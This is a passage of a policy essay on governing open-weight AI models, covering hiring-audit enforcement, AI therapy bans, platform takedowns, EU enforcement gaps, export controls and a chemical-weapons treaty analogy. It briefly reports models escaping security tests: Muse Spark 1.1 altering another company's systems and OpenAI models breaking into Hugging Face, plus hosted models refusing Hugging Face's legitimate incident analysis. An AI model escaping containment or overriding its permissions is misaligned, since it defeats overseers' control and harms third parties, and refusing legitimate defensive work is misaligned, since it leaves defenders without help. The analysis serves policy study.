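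The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. But in 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* still attributed the law's limited effect to employers' discretion over whether it covers them.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits. By November 2024 they had found 116, published in 44 reports and covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications. Some of that software may only store CVs, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies are breaking the law.

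Even a published audit may reveal little about bias, because many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity. For example, the tool with an impact ratio of 0.84 might have had another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex, of whom five advanced. If all 40 were women, the tool advanced 47 of 140 women, or 33.6%, and the true ratio is 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

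The employers who must arrange the audit also know little about the software. Most rent hiring tools from vendors, and the law imposes no duties on the vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that vendors give employers general summaries about fairness but no access to the training data or the model. It is also unclear whether an auditor should test each component or the whole system, and whether a change to the software requires a new audit before the year is up.

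Open weights would solve only part of this problem. In the Lyon example, an auditor could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, but the hiring tool runs on a fine-tuned version that the software firm has no duty to share. The firm could also replace that version the day after the audit.

### An agency that waited for complaints

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Few applicants could know that an employer had used a tool without telling them, so they had little reason to complain. Mayuga (2025), who then ran the department, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that it had not received a significant number of complaints. She said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

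New York State's comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

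The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible but unproven violations at the same companies, some involving the auditors' independence or the data they used. The more serious weakness is that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, and so had at least tried to comply. The review could not have caught a company that used a biased tool and published nothing.

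It is not entirely clear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that it could and rarely did. The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

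The city's approach has changed since then. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. Levine has also emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But the extra staff will make little difference to oversight of hiring software unless they start investigating employers that have published nothing.

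Illinois legislators have tried to make the duty harder to escape. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a state law, in force since January 2026, under which an employer violates civil rights if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. The law covers generative AI, so it could apply to a recruiter who pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot, even if no one calls it a hiring tool. The employer must also tell employees about the AI, but by June 2026 the state had postponed its detailed rules on how to do so.

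Starting in October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not audits. When someone sues for discrimination, its courts may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. This gives employers a reason to test their tools and keep the evidence, whereas under New York's law, publishing a bad result can be risky.

### Therapy chatbots in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois restricted AI therapy through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Under the act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy except through a qualified professional (quoted in levon003, 2025, *An Illinois AI therapy ban*). Peer support and religious counselling are exempt. AI tools may not talk to patients as therapists, make therapeutic decisions or create treatment plans. The state's professional regulator can investigate violations and fine violators up to $10,000 for each one,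 according to Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*.

At least one company, Ash Therapy, obeyed quickly by blocking users in Illinois from its mental health chatbot, according to The Express Tribune. Wellness apps such as Calm remained legal. Ash's withdrawal supports the lawful-actor reply, since a company that sells therapy has to advertise it and can't easily hide from a state regulator.

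AI therapy remained available despite the Illinois law. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* argues that people will take their problems to general chatbots instead. The potential demand is large. Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions* cites an April 2025 study that ranked therapy and companionship together as the leading use of generative AI, although companionship isn't therapy and the law doesn't ban it.

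A former Ash user in Chicago could open ChatGPT and describe the same panic attacks. Whether OpenAI is "offering" therapy probably depends on what it has claimed. The law firm Baker Donelson warns that phrases such as "therapist-like" or "24/7 emotional support" could bring a product under the law. A company that avoids such phrases has a good argument that it sells a general assistant, much as chatbot companies can avoid medical-device law by making no medical claims. If the user instead runs an open-weight model on a laptop, there may be no company offering a service.

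None of this requires adapting a model, because the user only has to type a different question. The law hasn't necessarily failed when this happens, since legislators may have wanted mainly to stop companies from selling software as a substitute for a therapist. But if the aim was to protect people from bad advice, Ash's withdrawal could have made things worse by sending its users to chatbots designed for other purposes. To find out, researchers would need to know where those users went and how they fared.

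Nevada had already restricted AI therapy when Illinois banned it (Rinehart, 2025, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*). By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had also banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Pennsylvania instead sued over psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional personalities (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). The suit suggests that authorities may be able to act against a general chatbot company when its product claims a professional role.

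### Hosts, payment companies and app stores

Companies that store, sell or advertise AI tools can restrict many users at once. They have often acted without a court order, but usually after a public controversy.

In an early case from 2022, Hugging Face had to decide whether to keep hosting GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had made it by fine-tuning an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously racist section of the message board 4chan. He let the model write over 30,000 posts there before he switched it off, and he also uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024), the site had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors use it without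 technical skill. Staff then decided to block access completely.

The block removed the easiest way to get GPT-4chan, but it could not undo the 30,000 posts already made. The original model and the posts used to fine-tune it were both public, so anyone with modest skills could have repeated the fine-tuning. Gorwa and Veale still see hosts as a possible point of control, but a difficult one, because a model is a tool with many uses as well as a piece of content. One user who objected to the block made the same point.

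Payment companies had a larger effect on Civitai, the site for sharing image models where Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 models labelled "celebrity". In May 2025 the company that processed Civitai's card payments withdrew. That month Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, which it had tolerated for years. It said it had to do so to secure a new payment processor.

By July 2025 users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven "celebrity" models in the earlier count, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same models. The ban may still have reduced the number of fake nude images, because many users choose whatever is most convenient. But the number of models online doesn't show how many images people made or how many victims the ban spared.

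App stores can remove a product from where most people would look for it. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 undressing apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. Both companies removed some after the group reported its findings, though they could have acted earlier under their existing rules against sexual content. The European Commission was still questioning both stores about such apps in December.

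Advertising is another weak point. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, accuses Meta of still earning money from ads for undressing tools. She and other members want the Commission to extend its proceedings against Meta to cover these ads.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. But a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and a visitor who finds one site closed can try another. Authorities can therefore reach some of the operators, but these results don't establish whether fewer people became victims.

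### Grok and the advantage of a hosted service

In January 2026, the social network X restricted its chatbot, Grok, after an international outcry. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs and had generated thousands of nude images, some of them of minors, according to The Brussels Times. X first limited image generation to paying customers and then said it would block Grok from undressing real people.

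X could do this because Grok was a hosted service. If users had run an open-weight image model on their own computers, governments would have had to look for the people who adapted it, the sites that stored it and the users.

X controlled the feature but left it available until the outcry, and journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get some sexualised images of real people. A hosted service gives the authorities one company to pressure, but they must keep checking whether it has done what it promised. Some users whom Grok turned away may also have moved to undressing apps, in which case harm would have fallen less than the number of images from Grok.

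### Europe's missing authorities

The affair helped persuade EU legislators to ban undressing tools, and some of them called the proposal the "Grok amendment". The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so there is a record of how well governments prepared for it but not yet of compliance.

A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament from the Green, left-wing, liberal and social democratic groups warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Grüne (2026), a press release from the Green members who organised the warning, notes that Austria had still not named a national authority, though the deadline was 2 August 2025. The signatories asked the Commission to look for violations from the first day without waiting for complaints, and to take legal action against countries that had not appointed an authority.

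Belgium had at least made plans. Its telecommunications regulator would probably lead the work, and the government had set money aside for it. But parliament still had to approve the necessary law, and nobody had set a date for the vote. The digital minister, Vanessa Matz, blamed the delay on the need to formally appoint several authorities.

The gap in three of the 27 countries matters most for products based on open models, because national authorities usually deal with apps that firms build on someone else's open weights. The Commission's AI Office could handle a case like Grok's itself. Regulators in other countries could presumably still act against an Austrian app sold there.

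The other 24 countries may not be fully prepared either, since an appointed authority may still lack investigators who can test an image generator. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reports that the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, was already urging all governments in October to enforce the ban. She told members that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of them.

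### Evasion, disobedience and missing enforcement

A function-level rule can fail because someone adapts a model to get around it, because people ignore it, or because nobody enforces it. These failures need different remedies. For example, stronger safeguards in the weights might slow down someone who adapts models, but they would not fix a hotline that loses complaints.

The records from New York and Europe most often show a lack of enforcement. New York's department seldom looked for violations, and three EU countries had no working system for punishing them. The app stores had a similar problem enforcing their own rules. None of these cases included a proper investigation that found an open-weight model had prevented enforcement.

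Deliberate disobedience is harder to count. The clearest examples are the New York employers that paid for an audit of a covered tool and hid the result, but nobody knows how many did this. Lax enforcement probably encouraged them. If a firm ignores the law expecting that nobody will check, the authorities are partly to blame too.

Recorded cases of evasion through adapted models mainly involve sexual images. Users moved thousands of models from Civitai to Hugging Face, and offenders on hidden forums trade models for making abuse images. But this kind of evasion is the least likely to leave a record. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home may never be noticed, whereas a state comptroller can inspect a city agency's files. The evidence therefore supports the claim that enforcement is the most common visible problem, but it does not show that evasion is rare.

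A fourth cause of some apparent failures is that the rule never covered the conduct. A New York employer that gives a tool's score slightly less weight than an interview doesn't need an audit, and a general chatbot can comfort someone in Illinois without its developer claiming to offer therapy. Legislators can cover some of this conduct by regulating the effect of a decision, as Illinois has done for hiring.

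The reply that lawful actors will obey function rules depends on firms expecting someone to check, and firms in New York had little reason to expect that. The city's first two years are therefore a poor test of how firms behave when a rule is enforced. A better test would be for the enlarged department to demand records from a random sample of employers, including those that have published nothing, and to do so again a year after the first fines.

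## Controls on releasing, hosting and exporting weights

A city has to check thousands of employers to enforce a hiring law properly, but relatively few companies build the most capable AI models. Hedlin cites one count in which American developers produced 59 significant models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and French and British developers one each. Governments could therefore regulate the supply of models by controlling which weights a developer may publish, a site may host or a company may send abroad.

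Controls on weights can't replace function-level rules on hiring. Any capable model can rank job applicants, so a government that blocked models for that reason would have to block nearly all of them. The case for controlling weights early rests on the harms that function-level rules handle worst, such as help with a biological weapon.

### Three ways to deal with modified models

Williams and colleagues consider what the EU and the UK could do about people who modify general models, assuming that both regulate the original developers. They describe three approaches, which governments can combine.

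A government could directly regulate the people and firms that modify models. It could then act against anyone who strips out a model's safeguards, and honest firms would know what the law expects of them. Even if modifiers only had to register, regulators would learn who is modifying models and how. But there are thousands of modifiers, and many are small firms that might give up modifying models, or ignore the rules because they expect nobody to check. Some would also fail to notice that a harmless-looking change had weakened a safeguard.

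Regulators could instead make the original developers responsible for the risks of later modification. These developers are few and well funded, and many already do some of the work of managing those risks. The developer of a hosted model can screen customers who want to fine-tune it, limit what they change and monitor the results. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures are impractical for open models, whose developers must rely mainly on steps taken before release, such as testing modified versions. This approach also gives the regulator no power over a modifier who does something dangerous. Developers might protect themselves by forbidding modification altogether or by storing customers' conversations for long periods.

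Under the third route, governments would clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers, or publish voluntary guidance, without adding new duties. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and they act only after harm has occurred, so the law burdens fewer firms. However, a victim would struggle to prove whose carelessness caused the harm, and small modifiers have little reason to follow voluntary guidance.

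Williams and colleagues recommend guidance at the very least, and duties on original developers whenever a government regulates them. They would add duties for modifiers only if monitoring showed enough harm from modified models. Anyone who altered a regulated model, and either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk had become unacceptable, would then have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable.

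This is a better trigger than the European Commission's one-third compute threshold. In research that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the methods examined for improving a finished model raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so the one-third threshold would miss it. Someone who removes safeguards to make weapons will not register, but failing to register would at least be an easy offence to prove.

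In 2025, Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. The Internet Watch Foundation has since described offenders who trained models on photographs of abused children, so there is now evidence to support direct rules on people who modify models to cause that harm.

### Testing and tiered release

If developers are to be responsible before release, someone has to decide which models they may publish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a tiered system, in which the form of release depends on how dangerous a model proves to be in tests. It would work roughly as follows:

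1. Government AI institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, agree on threat scenarios and on the level of ability that counts as dangerous.
2. The developer tests the model against those scenarios before publishing it.
3. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can publish the weights as usual.
4. If it exceeds the threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers can download it. Others might use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the weights.
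5. If no tier is safe enough, the developer doesn't release the model openly at all.

At present each company decides for itself. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that such benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but it does show why a common test would be useful.

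The fourth step is the weakest. Özcan and colleagues compare it with medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers. But one leak of a model's weights can give everyone a permanent copy. Suppose 200 vetted researchers download a model and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others (invented numbers). The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995^200 = 0.633, or about 63%.

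Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights stay where they are. They also take away much of what people want from open weights, including privacy and the freedom to change the model.

Testing an open model can be useful even though users can remove its safeguards afterwards, provided the test assumes the safeguards are already gone. OpenAI took this approach before releasing gpt-oss-120b, when it trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers critics who call testing open models pointless by noting that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. That is true but less convincing, because the developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards.

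### How the United States has treated published weights

American policy has mostly left published weights unrestricted. A 2024 report from NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting publication, though one part of it, *Geopolitical Considerations*, warned that published weights could help "countries of concern" build stronger AI industries.

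In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced an export control that required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Open-weight models were exempt under a provision, quoted in the LessWrong essay *The Open Weight Paradox*, that excluded any "published" model.

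If a company developed a closed model from an open one, the control applied only when the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. The software firm in Lyon used 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations to fine-tune its hiring model, about one 50-millionth of the first figure. The rule also exempted closed models that took less computing power to train than it would take to match the best open model, because there was little point in restricting an ability that anyone could download. Each better open release could therefore free some closed models from control.

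In May 2025, before the rule had much time to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the wider framework. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that BIS does not enforce the control on weights.

In June 2026, the department restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export. It suggests the department could have added the models to its list of controlled technologies instead.

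In August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release. It covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relies on American press reports. Participation is officially voluntary. American open-weight models are exempt for now, though the government may review them if their abilities increase sharply. Hess (2026) adds in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

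The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds because it covers models that nobody can withdraw once their weights are released. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the same testing.

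The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. Hedlin notes that the Energy Department promotes American open models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. Chinese developers have been treated less favorably. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible, after the White House accused Moonshot of copying American models by training on their output.

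### Where an export control could still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints, meaning places where something has to pass through a few people or organizations who can stop it. The developer is no longer a chokepoint once the weights are public.

Before publication, the developer is the best point of control because it has the only copies. A government could require a licence to publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability. To do this through export law, the United States would have to drop or narrow its exemption for published models, since developers could otherwise escape control by publishing.

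Governments can also restrict the sale of the data-centre chips needed to run or fine-tune models with trillions of parameters. This would not limit the use of models that fit on a laptop, including most of those people use to make sexual images.

American officials have also considered using the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. Listing Moonshot could cut off its supply of chips and software. Whether it would stop an American firm from downloading weights already on the internet is less clear, because the weights would be coming into the United States, not leaving it. However, SiliconANGLE writes that listing Chinese labs would effectively have barred American companies from their models.

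### What a ban would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would involve and whether a government could implement it. A ban would probably have to stop developers from publishing new weights, sites such as Hugging Face from storing them, cloud companies from running them for customers, and other firms from using them. All four restrictions would bind companies that a government can find, but only within its jurisdiction.

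MacCarthy proposes a narrower ban, of only those models that fail a mandatory safety assessment, whether open or closed, foreign or American. He argues that attackers would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. His claim is too strong for small models, which people can copy from many sites and run at home, but much more plausible for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban would therefore work best against the largest models, which are also likely to be the most capable.

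The usual objection to a ban is that it would stop honest companies while criminals kept their copies. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun control disarms only the law-abiding, and says that outlawed models would become as unattractive to ordinary companies as other goods on the dark web. But function-level rules already bind ordinary companies, which are not the main worry, so the ban would have to be justified by the attackers it delays or discourages. Nobody has measured how many that would be.

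Open models must also be able to pass the assessment. If it required safeguards that users cannot remove, every open model would fail, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting something similar. He says it opposes a ban in name but would ban everything that makes these models good. Testing what a model can do without its safeguards avoids the problem, since most models could still pass.

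### Models from other countries

A national ban has little effect on models that foreign developers have already released. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese labs, according to the Atlantic Council. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers could still have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Hedlin therefore opposes prohibition and wants the United States to build safer open models of its own. The government would set performance and safety standards and pay developers that met them, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. He adds that a country with its own advanced open models would find it easier to agree with China on limits, because both sides would be giving something up. The plan depends on safeguards that survive modification, which researchers have so far achieved only partly, by filtering the training data.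 It also would not remove the less safe models already available.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Making access harder could still be worthwhile against people who use whatever is convenient, but it would not be enough against a well-organised group planning an attack.

China may also restrict its own developers. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export limits on open models in July 2026, and he doubts that it will tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long. But President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI as a "historic opportunity" that same month. MacCarthy proposes making safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, partly to give China a reason to cooperate. If the two countries agreed on a threshold, the objection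 about foreign models would be much weaker, at least until developers elsewhere caught up.

### Free speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, which is especially strict about rules that require official permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was unconstitutional for this reason. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent.

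Programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, whereas weights have no human author, which also weakens a developer's claim to copyright. However, researchers publish weights for others to study, which resembles other scientific communication.

Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and prove that the law did not protect it. A licensing system for weights could work the same way, with a short deadline for testing and a judge to review any refusal. This would answer much of the objection, but courts might need secret evidence about weapons to decide a case. An unpublished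 framework like the White House's also makes such review difficult, because a developer may not know which standard it has failed.

Function-level rules are easier to defend here. A law against using software to discriminate punishes conduct, and nobody needs permission to publish the model.

### Research, security and competition

Restrictions on release can also take useful models away from defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines. The model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

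The industry letter published that month, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, makes the same general argument. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but says defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hosted services could meet part of this need by giving verified security teams less restricted versions of their models. That wouldn't help a team that cannot send its data to an outside service, or one still waiting for approval when an attack begins.

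Controls also harm competition. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that anyone can build specialised products around an open model, while the owner of a closed one will build only a few. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that customers who leave expensive closed models for free ones have simply decided that the extra ability isn't worth the price.

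These arguments are strong against banning all open weights, or all Chinese ones, but weaker against testing the few most capable models, because small firms rarely need the latest model and could keep using the others. Still, testing takes time and money, and an established company can withstand a month's delay more easily than a new one. A government could reduce the burden by paying for the tests and exempting models that are clearly less capable than those already available.

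### National dependence

Countries without a leading AI company have another reason to object to these controls. Many see open weights as the most practical way to avoid depending on a single supplier, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The American order of June 2026 showed the risk of such dependence when it cut off Anthropic's customers worldwide. A hospital in Brazil that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

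CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* examines a scenario in which the United States and China both restrict new open-weight releases. Other countries could keep their existing copies but would fall further behind each year. They could pool money to train their own models, although few could afford to match the leaders. Exporters could also promise trusted countries access to restricted models, but that would be less dependable than having copies of the weights.

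A country that adopts an open-weight model still depends partly on the developer. It can keep the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro forever, for example, but it relies on Moonshot for the next version. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China is giving away weights to sell the technology around them, as Huawei did with telephone networks. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* (Centre for Future Generations) observes that leading AI companies' advantage increasingly lies in the services, safety tools and infrastructure around a model.

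### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments have faced a similar problem with chemicals. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies have also used it to kill. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. It covers any toxic chemical unless the chemical is intended for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that use. This makes it illegal to use chlorine as a weapon, even though chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's lists.

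The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals by purpose, but it also lists those that need the closest control, limits how much of the most dangerous ones a country may hold, and requires countries to declare what they produce. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants.

| Part of the treaty | How it works for chemicals | Closest counterpart for weights |
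|---|---|---|
| Ban by purpose | Forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon | Exists for some functions, such as the UK and EU bans on tools for making sexual images |
| Lists | Name nerve agents such as sarin and the ingredients for making them | Partial: thresholds for computing power or dangerous abilities |
| Quantity limits | Allow each country at most one tonne of the most dangerous group | None for weights, though governments can count chips |
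| Declarations | Report production above set amounts | Partial: developers can report training and releases, but nobody can report every copy |
| Inspections | Check chemical plants and their records | Partial: testers can examine a model before release and inspectors can visit data centres, but not every private computer |

The most serious gap is the lack of a quantity limit. A laboratory may need only a few grams of a nerve agent to test protective equipment, while an army needs tonnes, so a large stock is evidence of a forbidden purpose. The number of copies of a model is not similar evidence, because a researcher and an attacker each need only one and can easily make more.

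Lists are also harder to write for weights than for chemicals. Sarin is the same substance whoever makes it, but fine-tuning produces a new file that may have different abilities. A list of named models would soon be out of date, so regulators would have to define the dangerous abilities and keep testing for them. Özcan and colleagues suggest borrowing from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the treaty. An equivalent board for AI could revise the tests as models and ways of modifying them improve.

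Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a closer counterpart in AI as long as advanced training takes place in large data centres, which are about as hard to hide as chemical plants. Inspectors could check there whether a developer had reported a training run and tested the finished model. Once the weights were published, inspectors would have no particular site to visit. The Convention requires each member country to criminalise what it prohibits for people on its territory, and a treaty on weights would need the same kind of national law against adapting a published model to a forbidden use.
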